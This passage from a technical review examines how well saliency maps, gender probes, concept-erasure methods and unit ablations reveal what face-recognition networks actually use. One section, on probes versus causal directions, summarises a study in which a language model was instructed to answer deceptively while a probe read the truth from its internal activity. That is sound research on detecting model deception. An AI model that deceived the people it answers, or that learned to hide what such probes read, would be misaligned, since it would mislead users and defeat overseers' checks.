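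The collection had 561 photographs of 95 people, eight regions to repaint and 3,648 sets of three pictures. Most of the repainting changed the face too little for a network to treat it as a new person, so only 543 sets, about 15 per cent, were usable for one network, ResNet-101. The table gives the percentage of identities that each method switched while marking 1 per cent of the pixels outside the repainted region.

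| Method | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | LightCNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DISE | 43.8 | 44.3 | 20.2 |
| Subtree EBP | 27.4 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Truncated contrastive EBP | 16.7 | 20.5 | 13.5 |
| Contrastive EBP | 13.2 | 19.5 | 12.1 |
| EBP | 14.3 | 9.2 | 2.7 |

Excitation backprop (EBP) traces an output backwards through active units and positive weights. The contrastive versions discard activity that two identities share. Subtree EBP starts from the internal units that most affect the three-way comparison. DISE covers small patches, mostly around the eyes and nose, and gives a patch more weight the more covering it harms the comparison. Williford and his colleagues invented the two best methods, DISE and Subtree EBP.

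Even DISE switched fewer than half of the identities at this strict setting. With 5 per cent false alarms, it switched 81.6 per cent on ResNet-101, and Subtree EBP switched 79.2 per cent. The two methods differed most on eyebrows, where DISE scored 72.3 per cent and Subtree EBP 6.5 per cent at the strict setting on ResNet-101. Williford and colleagues suggest that the network does not represent eyebrows separately from eyes, so a method that starts from its internal units can't tell them apart.

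They also made maps for ordinary photographs and saw no evidence that the networks used moles or scars. This is only weak evidence that the networks ignore them, since a method that can't distinguish eyebrows from eyes may well miss a mole.

*Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) objects to using three pictures, because a verification system compares the similarity of two photographs with a fixed threshold, and a third has no influence on the result. It proposes a separate map for each pair. Williford and colleagues had chosen three because maps for pairs nearly always mark the eyes and nose, whoever the people are. The three-picture design explains why a search ranked one person above another, while the pair design explains why a single pair counted as a match.

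### Scrambling the weights

A map that explains what a network has learned should change if that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. Gradient maps changed substantially, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which estimates importance on the coarse grid of a network's last convolutional layer and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM, also hardly changed.

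The unchanged maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training. The strongest edges on a face include those around the eyes, nostrils and mouth, so such a map would look convincing whatever the network did.

In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly assigned labels until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of them. These networks did no better than chance at labelling new pictures, yet Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

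*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test results depend on the pictures used. In a modified test, each picture contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop marked the correct object, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from its maps for a random one. Its failure on the original test therefore does not prove that it is useless for every task. Passing the test does not prove that a method is accurate either, because a procedure that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also produce a different picture when the weights were scrambled.

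### Removing pixels and retraining

Retraining can also test maps. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* replaced the pixels that a map ranked highest in every training and test picture with the average colour, then trained a new network. The more accuracy fell, the better the map's score. On three large collections of photographs, three basic methods, including plain gradients and Guided Backprop, did no better than removing pixels at random. Two methods did much better. Both compute importance values for many noisy copies of a picture, then one averages the squared values and the other takes their variance.

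This test measures association, meaning whether the removed pixels carried information about the label that the remaining pixels could not replace. It does not directly test causal use by the original network, because the new network may rely on other pixels instead. If a network recognises people only by their eyes, although their mouths would work equally well, a map that correctly marks the eyes gets a bad score. The researchers acknowledge this redundancy and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as they remove more pixels. That drop would show that the eyes and mouth were interchangeable, but not which of them the original network had used.

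The score also depends on how smooth the map is. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps raised their score to about the same as Grad-CAM's. Smoothing adds no information about the network. It probably raises the score because a new network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) therefore warns against ranking methods by this score alone.

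### Cues that nobody suspects

A map would be most valuable if it revealed a cue that nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps can do this, using classifiers for X-rays of hands and knees and for photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They then compared models that moved more than 85 per cent of other pictures into that class when the cue was added with models that moved fewer than 10 per cent.

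The maps usually marked the tag when an X-ray contained it, but maps of X-rays without the tag did not clearly show that the model relied on one. The maps also marked the tag for models that ignored it. These maps scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to a map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The methods did not reliably detect the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. The same difficulty would arise with face photographs from different sources, because a difference in camera or compression affects the whole picture and may produce no bright spot on the map.

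In an accompanying experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Without an explanation, the median rating for a model that relied on a planted cue was 4. With gradient maps averaged over noisy copies of the image, it was 3, whether or not participants had been told about possible false cues. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been told about possible false cues and who used a method that tests for a concept named in advance.

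*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a measure for comparing kinds of explanation. Such measures compare models that rely on a false cue with models that don't. Someone with only one model can't make that comparison, and may not recognise its maps as unusual.

### Face verification in 2025 and 2026

In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) identify another problem with Grad-CAM. The method enlarges its coarse grid on the assumption that each cell responds only to the pixels beneath it. They altered photographs to suppress the activity of one cell at a time and found that, in deeper face-recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid responded to the middle of the face. Grad-CAM could therefore mark the forehead when the information came from the nose.

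Their own method, FAME, changes one photograph in 500 small steps that lower the match score, then marks the pixels that changed most and blurs the result. To compare methods, they deleted the highest-ranked pixels from one photograph of each pair, 10 per cent at a time, and averaged the verification accuracy. They also tested insertion, adding the highest-ranked pixels first. A good map should give low accuracy for deletion and high accuracy for insertion. The table shows both accuracies in per cent for the largest of three networks, with deletion first.

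| Method | Sunglasses | Distant camera | Frontal and profile | Both frontal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 / 77.9 | 54.5 / 54.4 | 74.9 / 85.2 | 86.4 / 91.9 |
| Grad-CAM, element by element | 60.4 / 90.1 | 52.4 / 59.5 | 59.3 / 94.4 | 70.2 / 96.7 |
| CorrRISE | 58.4 / 91.2 | 51.4 / 58.8 | 56.3 / 96.1 | 86.5 / 96.8 |
| FGGB | 58.1 / 83.7 | 52.2 / 57.9 | 58.7 / 90.9 | 69.1 / 91.4 |
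| FAME | 56.1 / 92.1 | 52.7 / 60.2 | 55.8 / 96.2 | 65.7 / 96.7 |

CorrRISE covers random patches of the image and correlates their positions with the match score. FGGB traces each number in the embedding back to the pixels. Ordinary Grad-CAM did badly, partly because it averages over positions that face-recognition networks keep separate.

FAME's lead over CorrRISE is mostly small, and the insertion and deletion measures can disagree. For pairs of frontal faces, CorrRISE was best by insertion and worst by deletion. The networks were not retrained, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the damaged faces being unlike those in training. Zhang and Günther also tested their own method against a version of FGGB that they had to rebuild from its published description. The inpainting game would be a stronger test, because it has a known answer.

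Ozturk and colleagues avoid adding a map afterwards by building a network whose score divides into parts. It computes a list of numbers f for each of K patches and averages them to get the embedding F. For faces A and B, the similarity before scaling is

F_A · F_B = (1/K²) Σ_i Σ_j f_i^A · f_j^B

so each term belongs to one patch from each face. With patches of 28 by 28 pixels, K is 33 and there are 1,089 terms, only 33 of which compare the same position in both faces. A map of those 33 would leave out the rest. Accuracy was competitive with that of standard networks, but the breakdown explains only a network built in this way.

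### Combining importance scores with altered faces

FAME's altered photographs need not look like a different face, because tiny changes to many pixels can shift a network's output. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, make the changes visible by moving through an image generator's space of faces, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did, until a classifier's label flips. Separate predictors then estimate features such as lipstick or glasses before and after. The importance of feature a is

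φ_a = g_a(x′) − g_a(x)

where x′ is the altered face and g_a is the predictor for that feature. Averaged over 100 faces, make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the highest-scoring features for classifiers of age, attractiveness and gender.

Unlike a heat map, these scores are for named features. But they measure how much each feature changed in the picture, not how much that change affected the classifier. If the generator removes lipstick whenever it shortens the hair, lipstick will get a high score even if the classifier doesn't use it. The list of features can also be incomplete. One altered face had visibly shorter hair, but hair length got no score because the training data had no label for it.

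### A location is not a feature

Suppose a heat map correctly marks the mouth in a gender classifier's input. The classifier might be responding to lipstick colour, lip size, the curve of a smile or the texture of stubble above the lips. Covering the mouth removes all four, and repainting it may change them all. To separate them, an experimenter could recolour the lips without moving their outline, enlarge them without changing their colour, or smooth the stubble without changing the lips.

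Other features, such as the distance between the eyes, are relations between places. Covering either eye hides this distance, so a map could have a bright spot on each eye whether the network used only the distance or only eye colour.

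## Gender information inside face-recognition embeddings

Training a face-recognition network requires only identity labels, but the resulting embeddings contain much more than identity. In *SensitiveNets*, Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019) predicted gender with 97.7 per cent accuracy from the embeddings of a network trained only to recognise people. The predictions remained accurate with only a tenth of the numbers in each embedding. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (Metz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies predicted age, head pose, lighting, expression and glasses from face embeddings in much the same way. These features are therefore decodable. To find out whether gender also affects which faces match, researchers have tried to erase it from the embeddings.

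### Training a probe

The experimenter leaves the network unchanged, computes an embedding z for each of several thousand labelled photographs, and trains a probe on the embeddings alone. The simplest common choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a photograph shows a woman as

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + b))

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding, and b is a constant. With y = 1 for a woman and y = 0 for a man, training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

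−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The probe is linear because p depends on the embedding only through a weighted sum. The weights also define an internal direction.

As with Leuner's dating photographs, the people in the test set must not appear in the training set, or the probe could recognise them and repeat their labels.

A probe can succeed even if gender makes almost no difference to matching. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and, along one direction, women have a value of 0.05 and men have a value of −0.05, give or take 0.01. A probe can tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. But the similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their values along each direction, so this direction adds only about 0.0025 to the score of two women or two men, and subtracts about 0.0025 from the score of a woman and a man. If the threshold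 for a match is 0.40, this will hardly ever change the decision.

### Controls for a probe

Random labels show how much of a probe's success comes from recognising individuals. The experimenter tosses a coin for each person and labels all of that person's photographs "A" or "B" based on the result. Nothing in a face predicts the coin toss. If the training and test photographs show the same people and the probe scores 90 per cent on these labels, then a score of 97 per cent on gender is not impressive. If the test photographs show new people, the probe should score about 50 per cent, and a much higher score suggests that some people are in both sets.

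The capacity of the probe matters too, because a powerful enough probe can learn to extract gender from almost any form of the information, including raw pixels. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained several probes on the same ArcFace embeddings. (They are not the Ozturk and colleagues who built the patch-based network.) A linear probe had a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on women and men, of 65.1 per cent. A probe with four hidden layers reached 95.8 per cent. So no single figure describes how much gender information an embedding holds. A linear probe is appropriate for testing what a weighted sum can pick up, but testing whether any information remains requires the strongest probe available.

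An untrained network with random weights is also a useful comparison, because its embeddings still contain a good deal of information about the picture, such as a large dark area where long hair would be. If a probe scored 80 per cent on those embeddings and 97 per cent on the trained network's, only the 17-point difference would be due to training.

None of these controls tests causal use, because they all leave the embeddings and the match scores as they were.

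### Deleting a direction

To erase gender, the experimenter trains a linear probe, scales its weights w to length 1, and subtracts from each embedding the part that lies along w:

z′ = z − (w·z)w

The old probe now gets the same value, zero, from every face.

An example with two numbers per embedding shows how deleting the gender direction affects matching. Let the gender direction be w = (0.6, 0.8). Woman A has the embedding (1.0, 0.5), man B has (−0.2, −1.1), and woman C has (0.2, 1.1). The probe's weighted sum w·z is 1 for both women and −1 for the man. Deleting the gender direction moves A to (1.0 − 0.6, 0.5 − 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3), B to (−0.2 + 0.6, −1.1 + 0.8), which is also (0.4, −0.3), and C to (−0.4, 0.3). The table gives A's cosine similarity with B and C, and includes the deletion of another direction, (1, 0), for comparison.

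| Deleted direction | Woman A and man B | Woman A and woman C | Gender still readable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| (0.6, 0.8), from the gender probe | 1 | −1 | No |
| (1, 0), for comparison | −1 | 1 | Yes |

Both deletions ruin the matching because each makes two different people look identical, so a fall in overall accuracy would not show that gender was important. Deleting the gender direction makes the system confuse a woman with a man, whereas deleting the other direction makes it confuse two women.

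Real embeddings often have 512 numbers, so deleting one direction does far less damage, and a new probe can usually find gender along another. The experimenter therefore trains a new probe on the altered embeddings, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than chance. If the columns of U are the deleted directions, all perpendicular and of length 1, this multiplies each embedding by I − UUᵀ. The experimenter then measures how well new probes predict gender and how well the embeddings still match people, and repeats both measurements after deleting the same number of random directions instead. Ideally, the random directions should also account for as much of the variation between embeddings as the probes' directions do, because deleting a direction along which faces hardly differ will do little harm whatever it encodes.

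### INLP, LEACE and amnesic probing

This repeated deletion is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It guarantees that the probes trained during the process can no longer predict gender from the embeddings. Other probes might still succeed, but once a newly trained linear probe fails, other linear probes will probably fail too.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes linearly readable gender information in one calculation. It makes the average embedding of women equal to the average embedding of men while changing the embeddings as little as possible. On the data used for the calculation, no linear probe for gender can then achieve a lower training loss than one that ignores the embedding. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) consider methods like INLP harder to audit because they require repeated training.

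Neither method protects against nonlinear probes. Suppose that along some direction half the women have a value of 1, the other half have −1, and all the men have 0. Both groups average 0, so the best logistic probe gives everyone a probability of one half. But a probe that squares the value can identify every woman. Something like this evidently happens in real embeddings. When Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE, their linear probe's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 48.0 per cent, while the accuracy of the probe with four hidden layers rose from 95.8 to 96.0 per cent.

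Amnesic probing uses such an erasure method to remove a property from a model's internal activity, then measures how the model's behaviour changes. The removal may be incomplete or may also affect other properties. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced amnesic probing in 2021, found that a probe's accuracy for a property need not correspond to how much the task depends on that property, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decodability is Not Causality*. For face recognition, the behaviour to measure is the match score.

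### Deleting directions and learning a new matcher

INLP and LEACE use gender labels but no identity labels, so they cannot learn a better way to tell people apart. Much of the work on faces instead trains a new transform of the embeddings, with one objective that preserves identity and another that hides gender. If matching still works after this training, the removed gender information was not needed to recognise people. But as with the gender classifiers retrained on cropped faces, the original system may still have used it.

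SensitiveNets is a learned transform, made up of at least three layers. Morales and colleagues trained it on triplets of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, and rewarded it for bringing the first two closer together than either was to the third. At the same time, they penalised it whenever a gender detector gave any answer other than one fixed category. They retrained the detector for each new layer. Afterwards they trained fresh probes on 9,000 photographs and tested them on 1,800 others:

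| | Before | After | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity verification | 98.4 per cent | 95.8 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Gender, neural network | 97.7 per cent | 58.8 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Gender, support vector machine | 96.2 per cent | 56.3 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Gender, random forest | 95.1 per cent | 54.6 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Ethnicity, neural network | 98.8 per cent | 55.1 per cent | 33 per cent |

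The erasure was less complete on photographs from CelebA, where fresh probes still predicted gender with 65 to 67 per cent accuracy. Öztürk and colleagues rebuilt SensitiveNets from its published description and could not get the accuracy of their best probe below 92 per cent. This may be because they used a different face-recognition network and trained the probes on far more photographs. Another possible reason is that the layers of SensitiveNets are linear, and a linear layer can shrink a direction to a hundredth of its size without erasing it. A probe trained briefly on a small sample might miss such a direction, but Öztürk and colleagues rescaled every input to the same spread before training, which undoes the shrinking.

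Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Gender-Neutral Face Descriptors for Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition*, tested two ways of reducing gender information in the same embeddings. The first is a learned transform, AGENDA, which reduces 512 numbers to 256. It is trained both to identify people and to make gender predictors give each gender a probability of one half. For the second method, they calculated the principal components of 80,000 embeddings, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the embeddings vary along them. They then removed the components most correlated with gender, 8 of the 512 for ArcFace and 25 for a second network, Crystalface. The table gives the accuracy of a logistic probe and the share of same-person pairs that each system accepted when it wrongly accepted one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

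| | Original | Components deleted | AGENDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **ArcFace** | | | |
| Gender prediction | 76.0 per cent | 72.3 per cent | 64.0 per cent |
| Men's pairs accepted | 92 per cent | 92 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Women's pairs accepted | 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 89 per cent |
| **Crystalface** | | | |
| Gender prediction | 80.5 per cent | 75.7 per cent | 67.3 per cent |
| Men's pairs accepted | 84 per cent | 84 per cent | 67 per cent |
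| Women's pairs accepted | 80 per cent | 81 per cent | 67 per cent |

Deleting the components had almost no effect on matching, but this is weak evidence that the networks do not use gender. The probe lost only four or five points, so most of the gender information it could detect was still there. More importantly, removing gender from a network that uses it should mainly make the network confuse women with men, as in the two-dimensional example. Dhar and colleagues could not have observed this because they compared men only with men and women only with women.

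AGENDA did much more damage to Crystalface than to ArcFace. Dhar and colleagues found that Crystalface's 256 largest components, which carry most of the identity information, were generally more correlated with gender than ArcFace's. They suggest that gender and identity are more entangled in Crystalface, which would explain the greater damage.

### Ten methods under the same test

Studies of erasure are hard to compare because they use different photographs, probes and standards of matching. Öztürk and colleagues therefore tested ten earlier methods, including INLP, LEACE and SensitiveNets, and their own, TEMPER, on embeddings from the same ArcFace network. After each method had run, they trained four kinds of probe and reported the most successful one. They measured matching by the true match rate, the share of same-person pairs the system accepts when its threshold is set to wrongly accept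 one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Before erasure, the best probe predicted gender with 96.0 per cent accuracy and the true match rate was 97.6 per cent.

The comparison also included two controls that don't use gender labels. One keeps only the largest principal components, and the other keeps a random selection of the embedding's numbers. The table shows each method's highest true match rate with gender prediction at or below a given level.

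| Method | What it does | Gender at most 52.5 per cent | Gender at most 60 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TEMPER | Learns a transform | 82.4 per cent | 94.2 per cent |
| FaRM | Learns a transform | 76.7 per cent | 80.0 per cent |
| Multi-IVE | Deletes components that predict gender | 15.7 per cent | 68.8 per cent |
| IVE | Deletes numbers that predict gender | Not reached | 79.3 per cent |
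| Largest components | Ignores gender labels | 5.1 per cent | 82.3 per cent |
| Random numbers | Ignores gender labels | 4.0 per cent | 69.1 per cent |
| INLP, LEACE, SensitiveNets | | Not reached | Not reached |

At the 60 per cent level, keeping the 22 largest components without using gender labels preserved face matching better than IVE or Multi-IVE, which used those labels to choose what to delete. A fall in gender prediction may therefore depend little on which directions are removed. Öztürk and colleagues note that only one earlier study had included such a control, and that deleting in random order had worked just as well in that study.

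The control also accounts for most of TEMPER's success in hiding gender. TEMPER starts from the largest principal components, then adjusts them to keep photographs of the same person close together while penalising gender information that a separate classifier can find. With 22 components, the starting point lowered gender prediction from 96.0 to 58.4 per cent, and training lowered it further to 52.2. Training also lets TEMPER keep more components at the same level of gender prediction, and therefore match people better.

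The accuracy of a classifier that takes part in the training is a poor measure of how much gender information remains in the embeddings. In one version of TEMPER, that classifier's accuracy fell to 51.8 per cent or less, while a probe trained afterwards scored at least 62.2 per cent. Low accuracy in predicting gender can also mean that the embeddings have become useless for recognising faces. One setting of a method called DVPF brought gender prediction close to chance by giving almost every pair of photographs a similarity near 1, whether or not they showed the same person. Its true match rate was below 0.1 per cent.

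### When matching barely suffers

A small loss of accuracy may mean a large increase in errors. With SensitiveNets, accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.8 per cent, so the error rate rose from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent, more than two and a half times as high. TEMPER's best accuracy on the same collection of photographs, with gender prediction near chance, was also 2.6 points below the original, at 97.2 instead of 99.8 per cent. Under the stricter standard of one false match in 1,000, the corresponding loss was 15 points.

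If the loss really is small, the match score may have hardly depended on gender, as with the values of 0.05 and −0.05 above. The gender information may also have been redundant. Deleting the gender direction may make the embeddings of a woman and a man more similar, but differences in their eyes and noses may still keep the score well below the threshold. An experimenter could separate these explanations by looking at the scores as well as the decisions. If scores rise for pairs of a woman and a man but stay the same for other pairs of different people, the network used the deleted information even though no decision changed.

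A third explanation is incomplete erasure. Women's false match rate was 1.35 times the average of women's and men's rates before LEACE and 1.36 times afterwards. This near-constant imbalance does not rule out a role for gender information, because the best probe could still predict gender with 96 per cent accuracy after the erasure.

A large loss is ambiguous too, because the deleted directions may also encode hair length, make-up or face shape. Some loss is also unavoidable. Öztürk and colleagues point out that a person's identity determines their gender label, so an embedding that identifies everyone perfectly cannot be independent of gender. In a collection of 500 women and 500 men, an embedding that reveals nothing about gender can at best narrow the search to one woman and one man, so the system will name the right person half the time. But this minimum loss is small when the system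 compares two photographs, because each person would be confused with only one of the 999 others. The much larger losses in the table therefore come from how these embeddings mix gender and identity, and from the limits of the methods.

A deletion can even raise accuracy. Metz and colleagues studied four networks that identify people from photographs of the whole body. Removing some of the largest principal components generally made the networks better at picking the right person from a gallery, in a few cases raising their success rate by almost 90 per cent of its original value. The deleted components had clearly affected the match scores, but for the worse.

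### Which features shape the embedding

*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) examines which features are most closely tied to the arrangement of the embeddings. The study used CelebA photographs of 1,965 people and five face-recognition networks. For each of 40 labelled features, such as "male", "bald" and "smiling", it compared the distances between embeddings of people who shared the feature with those of people who differed in it. It measured the difference as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of distances, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

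The features with the largest gaps tended to be those that stay the same across a person's photographs. "Male" and "bald" vary little within a person, while "smiling" varies a lot. In all five networks, the correlation between a feature's variation within people and its gap was between −0.57 and −0.66. This fits the way the networks are trained, since they are rewarded for placing photographs of the same person close together, and changeable features make that harder. But this is only a correlation, and for gender, confounders such as hair and make-up remain.

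Leroy and colleagues also made controlled changes, using an image generator to vary one feature at a time in 40 synthetic people. They recorded the direction v in which each embedding moved, scaled it to length 1, and averaged

1 − v·v′

over pairs of nearby embeddings of the same person. The result is 0 if a change of head angle, for example, always moves the embeddings in the same direction, and about 1 if the directions are unrelated. In a check on artificial data, a small network gave low values for the features it needed and high values for those it had learned to disregard. The face-recognition networks gave the lowest values for head angle and age and the highest for contrast and lighting.

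These results are closer to evidence of causal use, although editing a face to change its age may also change its hair colour. The measure also does not account for how far each embedding moved, so a feature that shifted every embedding by a tiny amount in the same direction would get the lowest possible value despite having almost no effect on matching. Gender was not among the features varied in this way.

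The strong response to head angle may seem surprising, since a good system should recognise people from any angle. Metz and colleagues found something similar in four body-recognition networks. Logistic probes could predict gender, camera angle and which collection a photograph came from, and they generally predicted gender and camera angle better for the networks that identified people more accurately. Perhaps comparing bodies seen from different sides requires information about the viewpoint. But four networks are too few to establish a trend, and the two stronger ones also received images of 384 by 384 pixels instead of 224 by 224. The results also may not apply to networks trained on faces.

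### What a probe reads and what drives the output

In September 2026, Tiwari and colleagues compared the directions that a probe reads with those that affect the output, in a language model instead of a face-recognition network. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A linear probe can read from the model's activity whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of one layer into 16,384 directions. They ranked these directions first by the size of w·d, where w is the probe's weights and d is the direction, and then by how strongly a small change along the direction would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False".

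Only 12 directions were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance alone would produce fewer than one. The researchers then removed groups of directions from the layer, a kind of ablation. Removing directions that ranked high on both lists reversed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing directions that ranked high only for the probe reversed about 6 per cent, and removing random ones reversed 1 per cent. The probe's own reading changed more when they removed the probe-only directions than when they removed the shared ones.

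Some of this difference comes from the design, because the researchers selected the shared directions partly for their effect on the answer. When they chose the directions using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2 versus 8.5 per cent. Directions that only the probe ranked highly still affected the answer much more than random ones, so the model used at least some of the information that the probe detected.

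The method would carry over to the inner layers of a face-recognition network, with the match score in place of the preference for "True". For the final embedding, an experimenter can calculate how much a direction contributes to the match score by multiplying the two faces' values along it. A probe's weights are a poor guide to this contribution here too. They tend to be large where the difference between women and men is much larger than the variation within each group, but a direction matters for the score only if the values themselves are large. The percentages from Gemma do not apply to face recognition because they depend on the model, the layer and the task.

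## Removing face-selective units and internal directions

A simpler method than training a probe is to show a network pictures and search for single units that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. Neuroscientists have found similar neurons in monkeys, and researchers call both the neurons and the units face-selective. The stronger response is only an association, so it doesn't show that the units help to recognise faces, even though the name suggests that they do.

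### Face-selective units without any training

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) searched for face-selective units in untrained networks. They took AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, removed the layers that produce its labels and gave the rest random weights. They showed 100 of these networks greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, all similar in brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to the other pictures, at a significance level of 0.001.

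On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last layer met this standard. If no unit had a real preference, about 43 would show a difference that large, and half of those would respond less to faces, so most of the 250 did not pass by chance. When tested on pictures that were not used to select them, the units still responded more to faces. They also responded less to scrambled faces than to whole ones.

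Nobody had trained these networks to recognise faces, and they had no output for a unit to affect, so selectivity can't be evidence that a network uses a unit for anything. The selectivity probably arises because random filters respond more to some arrangements of light and dark than to others, and faces share a simple arrangement. Baek and colleagues also found units selective for 39 of 1,000 other object classes. These units were more common for classes whose pictures produced similar patterns of activity, with a correlation of 0.59.

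Baek and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the responses of face-selective units in an untrained network. They say that these units enable the network to detect faces, but the result shows only that faces can be decoded from the units' responses. The classifier did about as well with 465 face-selective units as with all 43,264 units. It also detected faces from units selective for the other objects, so the information was not confined to face-selective units. The number of face-selective units also does not measure what a network has learned. Networks trained on ImageNet with added faces had fewer of them than untrained networks, although those that remained were more selective.

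### Separate units for faces and objects

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained one network to recognise both faces and objects. They ranked its units by how much removing them reduced performance on each task. Removing the most important units for either task harmed that task much more than the other. The network had developed largely separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in its design required this. Other object categories also separated, to varying degrees.

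Removing units chosen because their loss harms face recognition is bound to harm it, so the informative result is the loss on the other task. If both tasks had relied on the same units, each removal would have harmed both. Testing both removals also rules out face recognition being the more fragile task, because it would then have suffered more from either removal.

Dobs and colleagues chose units by their effect, so their experiment does not show whether selective units matter. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) chose them by selectivity, in a model that processes both images and language. Suppressing the most face-selective tenth of the units impaired the model's face perception. Driving face-selective units towards their response to faces had the opposite effect. When 15 per cent of them were driven, the model reported a face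 in nearly every picture.

The paper concludes that the units are necessary and sufficient for face perception. The two experiments are good evidence that the units play a causal role. But activating many units at once may produce a pattern that no photograph would, so the second experiment shows that the units can make the model detect a face, not that it normally detects faces this way. Detecting a face is also a different task from recognising whose face it is.

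### Damage that an average hides

Other researchers have found that selective units matter no more than the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's selectivity as

(m − r)/(m + r)

where m is its average activity for the class that activates it most and r is its average activity for all other classes. A unit with averages of 6 and 2 has a selectivity of 0.5. In a convolutional network, they counted a whole feature map as one unit, meaning all the units that apply the same filter at different positions. One feature map in AlexNet's last convolutional layer contains 13 × 13 = 169 of the units that Baek and colleagues counted separately.

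Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on new pictures increased. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.43, mostly because of the early layers. Highly selective units in a network trained on ImageNet were no more important than others. They also found that batch normalisation, a training technique that usually improves accuracy, made units less selective, and suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful.

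Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the damage from removing a unit. They studied an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Those two losses lower the overall figure by (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to lower accuracy on the class it affected most.

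The accuracy losses matched what the units responded to, which chance would not explain. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. Some damage in the worst-affected of 365 classes will always be due to chance, particularly with only 200 test photographs per class. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor predictor of overall damage, so the two studies agree about the measurements but disagree about whether overall accuracy is the right measure of importance.

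Overall accuracy is usually not enough to establish whether a network uses a unit. Suppose that a unit in a face-recognition network matters only for people with thick beards, who appear in 2 per cent of the test pairs. If removing the unit lowers accuracy on those pairs from 95 to 75 per cent, overall accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the network did not use the unit.

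*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation can't show whether networks need selective units at all, because the networks were trained with those units present. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes penalising selectivity during training instead, then measuring how well the resulting networks perform. Like other retraining experiments, this does not show what an existing network does with its selective units.

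Recent work on language models gives more reason for caution about inferring importance from selectivity. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) selected units that responded more to one kind of task than to another. Removing them did not do significantly more harm than removing random units or those that responded least. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten internal directions that responded to people's names and found a correlation of −0.56 between selectivity and the effect of removal. With only ten directions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, so the true correlation could be zero or slightly positive. Even so, the result does not support the assumption that the most selective directions have the largest effects.

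### What replaces the missing activity

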